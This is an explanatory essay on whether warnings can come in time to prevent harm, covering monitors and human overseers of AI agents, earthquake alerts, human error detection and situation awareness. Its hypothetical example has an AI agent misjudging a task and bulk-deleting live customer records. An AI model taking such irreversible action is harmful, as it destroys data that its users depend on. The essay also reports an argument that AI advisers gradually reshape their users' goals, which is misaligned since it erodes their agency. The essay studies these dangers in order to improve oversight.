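# Whether people can be warned in time of harmful actions, their own or an AI agent's

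## What makes a warning timely?

A warning is timely when it reaches someone who can still prevent or undo the harm. People depend on such warnings for earthquakes, aircraft on converging paths and their own mistakes. They now also need them for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, often many in a row without a person approving each. An agent can delete a folder that a chatbot could only recommend deleting. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) places the change from chatbot to agent at the point where surrounding software lets a model's output alter something outside the model.

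In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to clear old files from its storage. The agent misjudges which files are old and starts a bulk deletion that includes live customer records. For ten minutes after the run begins, the storage system can restore the deleted files, and then it erases them permanently. That moment is the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent or reverse the harm. An engineer on duty is the overseer, the person responsible for watching the agent and stopping it if needed. A monitor, an automated system that examines an agent's actions, stated reasoning or internal activity and raises alerts, reads the agent's log for her.

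Six things have to happen before the files are safe. The mistake has to leave a trace (cue), in this case a burst of deletions in a folder the engineer never mentioned in her instruction. The monitor has to find the cue in the log (detection) and get a message to the engineer (alert). She has to work out what the message means (understanding), choose whether to stop the run (decision), and then stop it and restore the files (intervention).

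### The time condition

Each step takes time. Write *t* for the time a step takes and *T* for the time from the start of the harmful action to the point of no return. The warning succeeds only if

*t*(cue) + *t*(detection) + *t*(alert) + *t*(understanding) + *t*(decision) + *t*(intervention) < *T*

The lead time is the part of *T* that remains when the alert arrives, and the three human steps have to fit inside it. In the invented case *T* is 600 seconds. Here are two versions of the same afternoon, with the same agent and the same monitor:

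| Step | Quick decision | Slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cue appears in the log | 20 s | 20 s |
| Monitor detects it | 40 s | 40 s |
| Alert reaches the engineer | 15 s | 15 s |
| She understands it | 150 s | 150 s |
| She decides to stop the run | 60 s | 420 s |
| She stops it and restores the files | 45 s | 45 s |
| Total | 330 s | 690 s |
| Margin before 600 s | 270 s | −90 s |

In both versions, the alert arrives after 75 seconds, leaving a lead time of 525 seconds. In the slow version, the engineer understands the alert just as well, but she suspects that a colleague ordered the deletion and spends seven minutes trying to reach him, which makes her 90 seconds too late. A faster monitor would not have helped, because even if the first three steps had taken no time, the human steps would still have taken 615 seconds, more than the 600 available.

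Seismologists do the same subtraction. An earthquake early warning system detects the first tremors near the source and sends a message ahead of the slower, stronger waves. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (Marcou, Lux and colleagues, 2025) calculates a user's warning time by taking the arrival time of the strong waves, then subtracting the time at which the system issues the alert and the time the alert takes to reach the user. It notes that analysts often leave out this delivery delay, which is commonly a few seconds. *The Theoretical and Observational Limits of Earthquake Early Warning* (Minson) also subtracts the time people need to take precautions. These delays matter when there is little time before the strong waves arrive. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user who needs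 three seconds to act and a system that needs two seconds to detect, analyse and transmit. That user needs a theoretical warning of at least five seconds to act in time.

A sum of typical delays can also mislead, because it doesn't show how often the total delay exceeds *T*. Marcou and colleagues fitted a statistical model to delivery records from MyShake, a smartphone app that sends earthquake alerts on the US West Coast. Some users waited far longer than the median user, and the median delay rose with the number of people the app had to reach. The same problem arises with an engineer who usually answers in a minute but is sometimes in a meeting.

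### Oversight as signal detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the human part of this chain for AI. It presents a framework that computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers drew up after a 2025 seminar. They define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues and accumulates evidence until there is enough to warrant stepping in. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) had earlier applied the same idea to spotting inaccurate and unfair outputs in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

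In the framework, monitoring requires that the relevant cues are available and that the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Timing is part of the first condition. Gaube and colleagues observe that the interval between a cue and the possible failure limits what anyone can still do about it, and that hidden, delayed or scattered cues make monitoring worse. Intervention also requires that the overseer has the capability to act, which covers authority, skill and willingness, and that some intervention is feasible at that moment.

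The scheme is conceptual and includes no measured delays, but the group filled in a template based on it for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the decision to the other. Such a gap adds minutes of delay at the same step where the invented engineer lost hers. For systems of several interacting agents, the group concedes that real-time oversight may be infeasible and that guardrails may have to be in place before anyone deploys the system.

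Evidence suggests that the separate human steps matter. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. More time might not have helped them, because they did not know they needed it.

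People can have good reasons to decide slowly. *The complexity of signal detection* (2008), a US Federal Aviation Administration paper, examines cases in which air traffic controllers respond to an alert but hold off until they have more information. The engineer did the same when she went looking for her colleague. Whether waiting is prudent or fatal depends on *T*, which the person waiting may not know.

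Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The button shortens only the last of the six steps.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

So far the monitor has been right, but a real monitor is sometimes wrong. An alarm on a harmful run is a hit, and silence on a harmful run is a miss. An alarm on a harmless run is a false alarm, and silence on a harmless run is a correct silence. The hit rate is the share of harmful runs that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that do.

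Suppose the monitor gives each run a suspicion score and sounds the alarm above some threshold. Harmful runs tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. If the scores in each group form a bell curve of the same width, with the centres two standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them catches about 84% of harmful runs and falsely flags about 16% of harmless ones. Moving the threshold improves one of these rates but worsens the other. Lowering it by half a standard deviation catches about 93% of harmful runs but flags 31% of harmless ones. Raising it by the same amount from the midpoint cuts false alarms to about 7% but catches only 69% of harmful runs.

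Only a monitor that tells the two groups apart better can do that. Signal detection theory therefore separates two quantities, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models as overseers, explains. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer (two, in the example above). The criterion, *c*, is the overseer's threshold for flagging work as flawed. An overseer who catches more errors than last month may have become better at telling flawed work from sound work or may just have become more suspicious, and a single accuracy score cannot distinguish the two.

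Earthquake warning shows most clearly how much the threshold matters, because the effect has been quantified there. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) modelled a warning system better than any real system could be, with an earthquake's final size and extent available the moment it begins. Even this system makes errors, because shaking at a given spot varies by about a factor of two around the best estimate. The researchers simulated ten million earthquakes for a user who suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than a fifth of gravity.

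If the system alerts whenever damage is at least as likely as not, it catches 28% of damaging earthquakes, and 31% of its alerts are false. If it waits for a 90% probability, only 6% of alerts are false, but it misses 98% of the damaging earthquakes. If it alerts at a 10% probability, it catches 73%, and 70% of the alerts are false. (These last figures are shares of all alerts. The false alarm rate as defined above would be far lower, because small, harmless earthquakes are so common. Where harm is rare, even a good alarm is mostly wrong when it sounds.)

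Which setting is best depends on costs, and Minson and colleagues give a formula for it. Let *r* be the cost of the preventable damage divided by the cost of the precaution, *m* the number of misses per hit and *f* the number of false alarms per hit. The share of the preventable loss that the system saves is then

(1 − (*f* + 1)/*r*) / (*m* + 1)

For a user whose potential loss is 100 times the cost of acting on an alert (*r* = 100), alerting only when the probability of harm reaches 50% saves 28% of the loss. Alerting at 5% saves 80%, although 79% of those alerts are false. A printer who loses $1,000 when the presses jam and $200 when he shuts them down has an *r* of 5, so even a perfect system could save him at most 80%. Crawling under a desk takes almost no effort, so *r* is large, but an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs so much that the warning may not be worth having.

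Pausing a deletion unnecessarily does relatively little harm, which favors a monitor that raises alerts even on weak evidence. But the formula assumes that the user acts on every alert, and people do not reliably act on one that follows ten false alarms.

The four outcomes also leave out time. An alert that reaches the engineer after eleven minutes, when the files are already gone, still counts as a hit by the definition above. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, accounted for time by plotting unnecessary alerts against collisions, using models of the sensors, the vehicle's motion and the driver's response. A correct alert that comes too late for the driver to brake then counts as a collision. It seems right to score monitors for AI agents the same way, by harms averted, with the overseer's delays included.

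### Why early warnings rest on weaker evidence

Sounding the alarm sooner is difficult because evidence takes time to arrive. "Small and large earthquakes begin in similar ways," says the seismologist Annemarie Baltay in USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning! New Study Examines Safety Potentials and Limits* (2018), so nobody can know at the start how large an earthquake will become.

In their 2018 paper, Minson and colleagues considered an earthquake that starts off the northern Californian coast and ruptures southward along the San Andreas fault towards San Francisco, growing to magnitude 8. After 20 seconds it has reached magnitude 7, but the expected shaking in the city is still only 2% of gravity. A forecast of 20% of gravity becomes possible after about 67 seconds. Residents who accept alerts for light shaking get about 48 seconds of warning, while those who want alerts only for very strong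 shaking get about 8. Most ruptures that look like this one at 20 seconds stop long before they get near the city, and residents who choose the longer warning would be alerted to all of those too.

The deletion example raises the same problem. A burst of deletions in an unmentioned folder appears after 20 seconds, but an agent that had only found more old files would produce it too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when overseers step in only on exceptions, monitoring needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. Suppose such a signal appears only after five minutes, when the agent deletes a file that a customer opened that morning. With the monitor's 55 seconds and the quick engineer's 255, the total comes to 610 seconds, so she is ten seconds too late to save the files, despite having strong evidence.

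The trade-off between evidence and speed is not fixed, though. Clear evidence can shorten the human steps. If an alert that names the customer's file takes her one minute to understand instead of two and a half, the total falls to 520 seconds and the files survive. Better sensing can also speed up a warning without loosening the threshold for issuing it. Marcou and colleagues replayed recordings of two large earthquakes that struck Türkiye on the same day in February 2023 through a warning algorithm that needs readings from four stations before it issues an alert. The first alert came after 4.6 seconds where stations stood close together near the source, and after 10.4 seconds where they were sparse.

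When the window for a warning is too short for any human step, designers can automate the whole process. Minson and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that no scientist or emergency manager has time to approve an earthquake alert before it goes out. With software, designers can also use a pre-execution check to hold an action until someone or something has judged it, so the time limit does not start before then.

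### Notifications and forecasts

People use the word "warning" for many other things. In Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes*, researchers at University College London say that no common definition separates a warning from an alarm, an alert or a forecast. But they hold that a warning must leave enough time to act, and by that test two kinds of message are not warnings.

A notification that comes after an irreversible act is too late to warn of that act. If the engineer learns in the twelfth minute that the run has finished, the message may be accurate and useful, for instance to the customers, but it cannot save the files. Marcou and colleagues map a similar "late-alert zone" around an earthquake's source, where phones would buzz after the strong waves had arrived. A late message can still be a timely warning about something else. If the agent has three more folders on its list,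 learning about the first lets the engineer protect the others, and after-the-fact monitoring depends on that.

A forecast that a technology is dangerous, such as "Agents will sometimes delete the wrong data," may be true and well supported, but it gives the engineer no reason to stop this run rather than yesterday's. Researchers at University College London make the same distinction for earthquakes. Geologists know most of the places where major earthquakes occur, which gives a city years to write building codes, but the warning of a particular earthquake gives people perhaps a minute. The researchers also list disasters in which warnings did not lead to action despite impressive expertise, including the 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and the European floods of 2021.

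People who act on a forecast can change *T* itself. A company that expects its agents to make mistakes can set its storage to keep deleted files for thirty days instead of ten minutes. The engineer who took 690 seconds would then have nearly a month left.

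## Do people notice when they are about to do harm themselves?

If the engineer in the deletion example clears the storage by hand, with no agent or monitor, she must complete all six steps from cue to intervention herself. Whether she does so in time depends a good deal on the kind of error she makes. She might type the wrong folder name, or forget her plan to leave out the live customer records. Or she might delete exactly the files she intended to, in the mistaken belief that nobody needs a record that has gone unopened for a year.

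In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason divides errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, the plan is sound but the person carries it out wrongly. In a lapse, the person forgets part of the plan before getting to it. In a mistake, the plan itself is faulty, so carrying it out carefully makes the harm more certain.

Before Reason, Norman (1981) had examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, in *Categorization of Action Slips*. Many were harmless, as when someone threw a shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, but one was not. An experimental text editor had separate modes for writing text and for giving commands, and a user typed the word "edit" in the wrong mode. Those four keystrokes destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage.

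Norman argues that people notice a slip by comparing what happened with what they expected, but only if they compare at the right level. He describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window", and kept repeating the request through several rounds of confusion. Norman thinks the driver missed the mistake because he was checking whether the word "window" had come out properly, which it had.

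When someone makes a mistake, the action goes as they expect, so they have no mismatch to notice. The engineer who deletes year-old records expects them to disappear, and they do. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, conclude from the research that people can discover a mistake only from its outcome, or when another person or a physical obstacle stops them. Some lapses are nearly as hard to notice, because there is no action to examine. Norman observes that if a person forgets both the act and the intention behind it, she and any onlooker have little evidence that she forgot something.

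### How often people catch their own errors

Carl Martin Allwood (1984) had 16 people think aloud while they solved two statistical problems. They caught 87% of their execution errors, which resemble slips, but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method, which resemble mistakes. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reviews this experiment and another with less clear results, by Rizzo and colleagues (1987), in which 16 people searched a database and caught 1,097 of their 1,277 errors. In one condition, they missed similar shares of slips and lapses (16%) and of the mistakes they made in reasoning about unfamiliar problems (18%). In the other, they missed 5% and 32%. How often people notice their mistakes seems to depend on the task. Mistakes are relatively easy to notice in a database search, because a person who gets the wrong record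 can usually see that it is wrong.

Outside the laboratory, Abigail Sellen asked 75 people to keep diaries of their everyday errors and how they discovered them. Her *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) draws on nearly 600 of these errors. By Alexander's account, people caught 11% of the errors from the action itself, 40% from its outcome, 8% because something physically blocked them, and 16% because somebody else stepped in. Sellen treated the remaining quarter, lapses, as a separate problem. People therefore most often noticed an error from a result that had already happened. The diaries also make people seem better at catching errors than they are, since nobody can record an error that nobody noticed.

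The results are much worse when an independent observer counts the errors. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander also reviews, an observer watched nine nurses give out medicines and counted 93 errors, none of which the nurses noticed. The investigators estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, but staff had filed only 36 reports. When patients did badly on the wrong medication, their symptoms could have alerted staff, but staff attributed them to the illness or to a reaction to the drug.

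Alexander's own data come from 245 incident reports, most of them by airline crews. In the 224 where she could tell who spotted the error, it was the person who made it in 24%, another crew member in 19% and air traffic control in 53%. These figures show how much aviation relies on other people to catch errors, but they probably understate how often pilots catch their own, because a pilot who corrects a wrong setting at once has nothing to report.

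People may notice an error without correcting it. According to SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in an aviation safety reference, people detect on average 86% of their own errors in routine action and 70% of their errors in reasoning about unfamiliar problems. They both detect and correct about 70% and 25%, respectively. SKYbrary gives no source for the individual numbers, so they are rough at best, but a large drop for faulty reasoning is plausible. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason notes that even after a mistake is discovered, people may argue about whether it was one. The engineer's colleague, for example, might still be defending the deletion when the ten minutes run out.

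### A signal that arrives with the act

The brain registers many slips very quickly. William Gehring and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people made fast choices (*A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation*, 1993). When someone responded wrongly, a wave of negative voltage appeared over the front and middle of the head. Michael Falkenstein and colleagues had reported the same wave in 1991. Psychologists now call it the error-related negativity, or ERN.

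According to *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, the wave starts about 6 milliseconds before the response and peaks about 80 milliseconds after it. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* gives similar timing, with the wave starting around the time of the response and peaking 50 to 100 milliseconds later. A slower positive wave follows and peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds later, according to *Metacognition in human decision-making*. Blavier and colleagues tie this second wave more closely than the first to noticing an error, because it does not appear when a person corrects herself in time.

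Six milliseconds is too short to stop a finger. If pressing the key does irreversible harm, the ERN comes too late to count as a warning in the sense used here, however accurate it is. It is useful if the action can be undone for a second or two, as when an email program holds a message before sending it. The ERN was also smaller when experimenters asked people to favour speed over accuracy, according to Blavier and colleagues.

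People stop some wrong movements in time. In choice experiments, the muscles of the wrong arm sometimes begin to contract, but too weakly to produce a response, and the person then responds correctly. Blavier and colleagues cite studies in which such abandoned errors were ten times as common as completed ones. Counting only completed errors therefore misses the many that people stop in time.

*The Error-Related Negativity, Self-Monitoring, and Consciousness* describes the error-related negativity (ERN) as the product of a comparison between the action under way and the action the person intended. If this account is right, the signal can't warn people when they do what they intended but the intention was mistaken. An engineer who is deleting exactly what she means to delete would get no warning from it.

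### Can the body warn earlier?

The best-known claim that people can notice when they are about to harm themselves comes from an experiment with a card game. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1997) gave each player $2,000 in play money and four decks. Every card in decks A and B paid $100, and every card in C and D paid $50. Some cards also carried a penalty, and the penalties in A and B were so large that players lost an average of $250 for every ten cards they drew from those decks, while ten cards from C or D gained them $250. Players, who knew none of this at the start, turned over 100 cards while electrodes measured tiny changes in sweating. From card 20 onwards, the experimenter stopped the game at intervals to ask what they knew and felt about it.

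By about the tenth card, after some losses, the ten healthy players had begun to sweat slightly more before reaching for a bad deck. They voiced a hunch about the decks only at around card 50. By card 80, seven of them could explain which decks were bad and why. The other three never could, but they still chose well. Six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, did not sweat more before reaching for a bad deck. They kept choosing the bad decks, even the three who could explain what was wrong with them. The researchers concluded that unconscious signals from the body guide people before conscious knowledge does.

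Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) suspected that the questions in the 1997 study had been too vague to reveal what players knew. In *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, they ran the game with 20 people and asked them to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Players who chose well could nearly always report knowledge good enough to explain their choices, and some had that knowledge before they acted on it. This suggests that the hunch stage reported in 1997 was partly an effect of asking open questions.

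Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that their hypothesis never required conscious knowledge to be absent. They argued that emotional signals help people decide well whether or not they know the odds, and that knowledge alone is not enough, since three patients knew the odds and still chose badly. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives up the claim that matters here, that the warning comes before the knowledge. Navindra Persaud and colleagues (2007) had players bet on their own choices and found that Maia and McClelland's detailed questions made people aware of the good strategy sooner. The questions may therefore have created some of the knowledge they were meant to measure, and the dispute remains open.

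A 2002 experiment by Ian Tomb and colleagues seems more damaging to the idea that the skin response warns people of bad choices. They rearranged the decks so that the good ones carried both the larger wins and the larger losses. Players still learned to choose the good decks, but they sweated more before choosing them. The skin response may track the size of the stakes rather than how bad the choice is. Even on the original interpretation, the signal developed only after players had lost money, and a person about to do something irreversible for the first time has no such losses to learn from.

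### When a feeling about a situation deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied experts such as firefighters, who sometimes sense trouble before they can explain it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition can be trusted only under two conditions. What a person can observe must be reliably connected with what happens next, and she must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn the connection. Her confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

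In one story, an early twentieth-century physician had a reputation for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and the hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. He had plenty of practice and feedback, but all of the feedback seemed to confirm his hunches.

### Harm the actor never sees

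According to Sellen, as Alexander summarises it, a person recognises a bad outcome only if she expected something definite, can observe what happened, keeps watching, and connects the result with her own action. A long delay breaks that connection because many other things happen before the harm shows. When the harm is spread out, there may be nothing for her to observe. For example, a doctor who prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic adds slightly to the resistance of bacteria that may infect somebody else's patient years later, but no single prescription makes a detectable difference.

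People sometimes fail to consider consequences they could foresee. The American sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), began with ignorance and error, by which he often meant the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. He then described the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the direct result so much that she does not consider any other. Basic values can have the same effect when a person feels bound to act whatever the consequences. Better cues would do little in either case.

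Merton's last source of unanticipated consequences is public prediction, which can change the behaviour it describes. He thought Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers had helped spur the labour unions that then slowed the trend. Similarly, a warning that people heed in time can look like a false alarm afterwards.

People can also miss gradual harm because each step can turn out just as they expected. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) apply this to AI in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. People have a sense of agency, a feeling that they are the cause of what they do. According to the leading theories, it arises when the result of an action matches a prediction, and for bodily movements the comparison takes about a second. With it, a person can tell whether she moved her own arm or somebody else moved it, but not where her goals came from. Someone who follows an AI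 system's advice and gets the result she expected will feel in control each time, even if over many rounds she considers fewer options and comes to want different things. Mitelut and colleagues find nothing in human biology or psychology that would alert her, and they argue that systems built to satisfy people's intentions will end up reshaping those intentions.

The first half of this argument is persuasive because it follows from how the comparison works. The second half has much weaker support, resting on a conceptual analysis and on simulations in which simple learning programs stand in for people. In the simulations, an AI adviser could change a person's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. Nobody has measured such a process in a human population over years. Other people may also still notice the effect when the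 person affected has no inner warning. Mitelut and colleagues cite legislative proposals against designs that lead users into unwilling decisions about their personal data, which lawmakers could propose only because someone had seen the effect from outside.

### Looking for the error on purpose

Even when people don't notice that a plan is wrong, they can decide to search it for faults. In Klein's premortem, a team imagines before a project starts that it has already failed, and each member writes down why. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), Klein supported the method with a 1989 study. By his account, it showed that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Many management guides repeat the figure.

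In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events, then counted and classified their reasons. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when told the outcome was certain than when told it was only possible. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference by itself. The researchers did not check whether the reasons were correct, so the study cannot show that anyone became better at foreseeing failure. It does support the idea that people who assume failure will think of more ways it could happen, and a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) later found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than ordinary criticism did. That may be healthy, but it does not show that premortems prevent failures.

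The evidence for surgical checklists is far better, because researchers have counted deaths. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items and requires the team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Before the incision, the team confirms aloud the patient's identity, the operation and its site on the body, while an error can still be corrected without harming the patient. A confirmation prompt similarly makes a user pause before a click.

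*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery at eight hospitals around the world before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had surgery there afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covered more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

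| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither study had a control group, so other changes in the hospitals could have hidden an effect or produced one. The Ontario sample is large enough to rule out anything close to a halving of deaths there. But the two studies may not have tested the same thing. In the first, local teams introduced the checklist with training and observers, and the share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. In Ontario, hospitals had to report publicly how often they used a checklist. They reported near-perfect use, but a nurse can tick every box on a form without the rest of the team listening.

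A randomised trial in Norway supports the 2009 result for complications. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. A checklist therefore seems likely to prevent complications when a team really stops to use it, but the evidence that it saves lives is weaker.

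A surgical checklist mostly prevents slips and lapses, such as operating on the wrong knee or forgetting an antibiotic. A team can confirm every item and still perform an operation the patient did not need.

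## How do people in high-risk work see trouble coming?

A checklist helps with faults that someone has thought to list. Air traffic controllers, pilots, fire commanders and intensive-care nurses also have to notice unlisted trouble while it is still developing. The most widely used account of how they do so comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. Her *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. She argues that limited attention and working memory are critical constraints on them.

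### Three levels in one piece of airspace

Suppose an air traffic controller is handling two airliners on crossing routes, which must stay at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or five miles apart horizontally. One is flying level at 24,000 feet. The other is climbing through 20,500 feet at 1,500 feet a minute, and she tells its pilot to stop at 23,000. The pilot mishears her and reads back "24,000". The two aircraft are 35 miles apart and closing at ten miles a minute.

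The controller perceives the wrong number when she hears it. She understands it when she compares it with her instruction and realises that the pilot is heading for an altitude that another aircraft occupies. But both of these concern something that has already happened. She has a warning only when she carries the two flight paths forward and sees that they meet, because that tells her harm is coming and how long she has to prevent it. The later she notices, the less there is to project and the less time she has:

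| What the controller notices | Time left before the aircraft are too close |
|---|---|
| The wrong number in the pilot's reply | 180 s |
| The aircraft climbing past 23,000 feet | 80 s |
| The aircraft levelling off at 24,000 feet | 40 s |
| The aircraft five miles apart | None, and 30 s to a possible collision |

Projecting what will happen depends on perceiving and understanding what is happening now. Suppose a pilot reads back the wrong altitude to an air traffic controller. If a colleague is talking to her at the time, she may not take in the number, so she has nothing to understand. If the pilot says 24,000 feet and most flights on the route cruise at that altitude, she may hear the number correctly but think it is right. Or she may realise that the pilot has the wrong altitude but assume that another aircraft in the way will have turned by then, in which case only her projection is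 wrong.

Misheard instructions are a common problem in air traffic control. In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task* (1997), Endsley and Mark Rodgers cite a review of minor and moderate separation errors at US centres that handle traffic between airports. Faulty read-backs played a part in 20% of those errors.

### Freezing the simulation

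Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure situation awareness. A researcher freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator what was happening and what was about to happen. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's record, so operators don't have to rate their own awareness.

Endsley and Rodgers adapted the method to replays of 14 real separation errors. Twenty working controllers in Atlanta each watched replays of the ten minutes before an error. The screen went blank two minutes before the error and again when it occurred. Each time, the controllers marked on an empty map every aircraft they remembered and answered questions about each one.

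On average, about 13 aircraft were present and the controllers remembered 67% of them. For the aircraft they remembered, they gave the right altitude 60% of the time and the right speed only 28% of the time. Yet they identified 86% of the pairs that had lost separation or were about to. They probably concentrated on the few aircraft that might conflict, so this result need not contradict the idea that projecting depends on perceiving. In heavier traffic they remembered fewer aircraft, and less about each, but were no worse at identifying the conflicting pairs.

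The drawback of concentrating in this way is that the controllers picked out only 23% of the aircraft that had not yet finished carrying out an instruction, such as the climbing airliner in the example.

The 86% figure also overstates their foresight. Half of the freezes came when the aircraft were already too close, so the controllers were partly reporting conflicts they could see. The question also prompted them to look for conflicts, and nobody prompts a controller on shift to do that. The researchers did not score pairs that a controller named wrongly, so the 86% is a hit rate without a false alarm rate, and a controller who named every pair would have scored 100%.

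SAGAT tests what people can recall after the display is gone. A controller who looks up a speed whenever she needs it may have no reason to remember it, but she will score as if she were unaware of it. Endsley and Rodgers reply that people recall such details reliably when actively working in a simulation, but the controllers in their own study were only watching. SAGAT can also miss what people sense but cannot put into words.

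### What people report after things go wrong

In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, Debra Jones and Endsley (1996) took incidents from a voluntary reporting system that NASA runs for pilots and controllers, and classified each awareness error by level. Endsley and Rodgers give the sample as 146 incidents, while Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016) give it as 143 in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*. Schulz and colleagues applied the same scheme to 200 reports from German hospitals and found an awareness error in 163 of them.

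| Awareness errors in | Perceiving | Understanding | Projecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation incidents, all | 76% | 20% | 3% |
| Aviation incidents involving controllers (33) | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Hospital incidents (163) | 47% | 39% | 15% |

In aviation, most errors happened because people did not take in the information. In about half of the controllers' errors of perception, they did not look at information that was available, usually because another task had distracted them. Errors of understanding were more common in the hospitals. Schulz and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a pilot always has the same instruments in view, whereas an anaesthetist must decide what information to seek.

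When one error led to another, Schulz and colleagues counted only the one at the most basic level, so the small share of projecting errors does not show that people are good at foreseeing trouble. For example, if nobody attached the sensor that measures a patient's blood oxygen, and so nobody realised that the oxygen was falling, they counted only an error of perceiving. Even with this rule, their two experts initially agreed on the level in only 67% of cases.

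Voluntary reports also can't show how often such errors happen. Like the incident reports that Alexander studied, they leave out errors that someone corrected at once. In the hospitals, people were less likely to report severe complications that might lead to a lawsuit.

### When a situation stops matching expectations

Gary Klein, whose premortem method appeared in the previous section, studied people who did see trouble coming. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco asked experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made. In more than 80% of these decisions, the commander recognised the kind of situation and knew at once what to do. Commanders rarely compared options.

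In Klein's model of recognition-primed decision making, a fire commander who recognises a kind of fire also knows which cues matter, what he can achieve, what usually works and what should happen next. If there is time, he imagines carrying out the usual action and changes it if he foresees a problem. He can also notice that he has misjudged the fire when events stop matching his expectations.

In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like a kitchen fire in a single-storey house. The fire hardly responded. The living room was hotter than he expected, and it was too quiet. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed.

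The lieutenant's case complicates Endsley's account, because he never projected the collapse. He left because he realised that he no longer understood the fire. Pilots can learn to do something similar. In a talk reported by FlightGlobal, Patrick Veillette of the private aviation company NetJets said the best sign that a pilot has lost awareness is an unresolved discrepancy between two sources of information.

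Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) found that experienced nurses in a unit for newborn babies could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, though at first the nurses could not say how. When asked detailed questions about particular babies, they described the cues they had used. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

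Commanding firefighters and nursing babies both meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trustworthy intuition: reliable cues and long practice with clear feedback. Heat, sound and the effect of water are clues to where a fire is burning, and a commander usually finds out within minutes whether he read them correctly. A nurse sees many babies, watches each for hours and then gets the test result.

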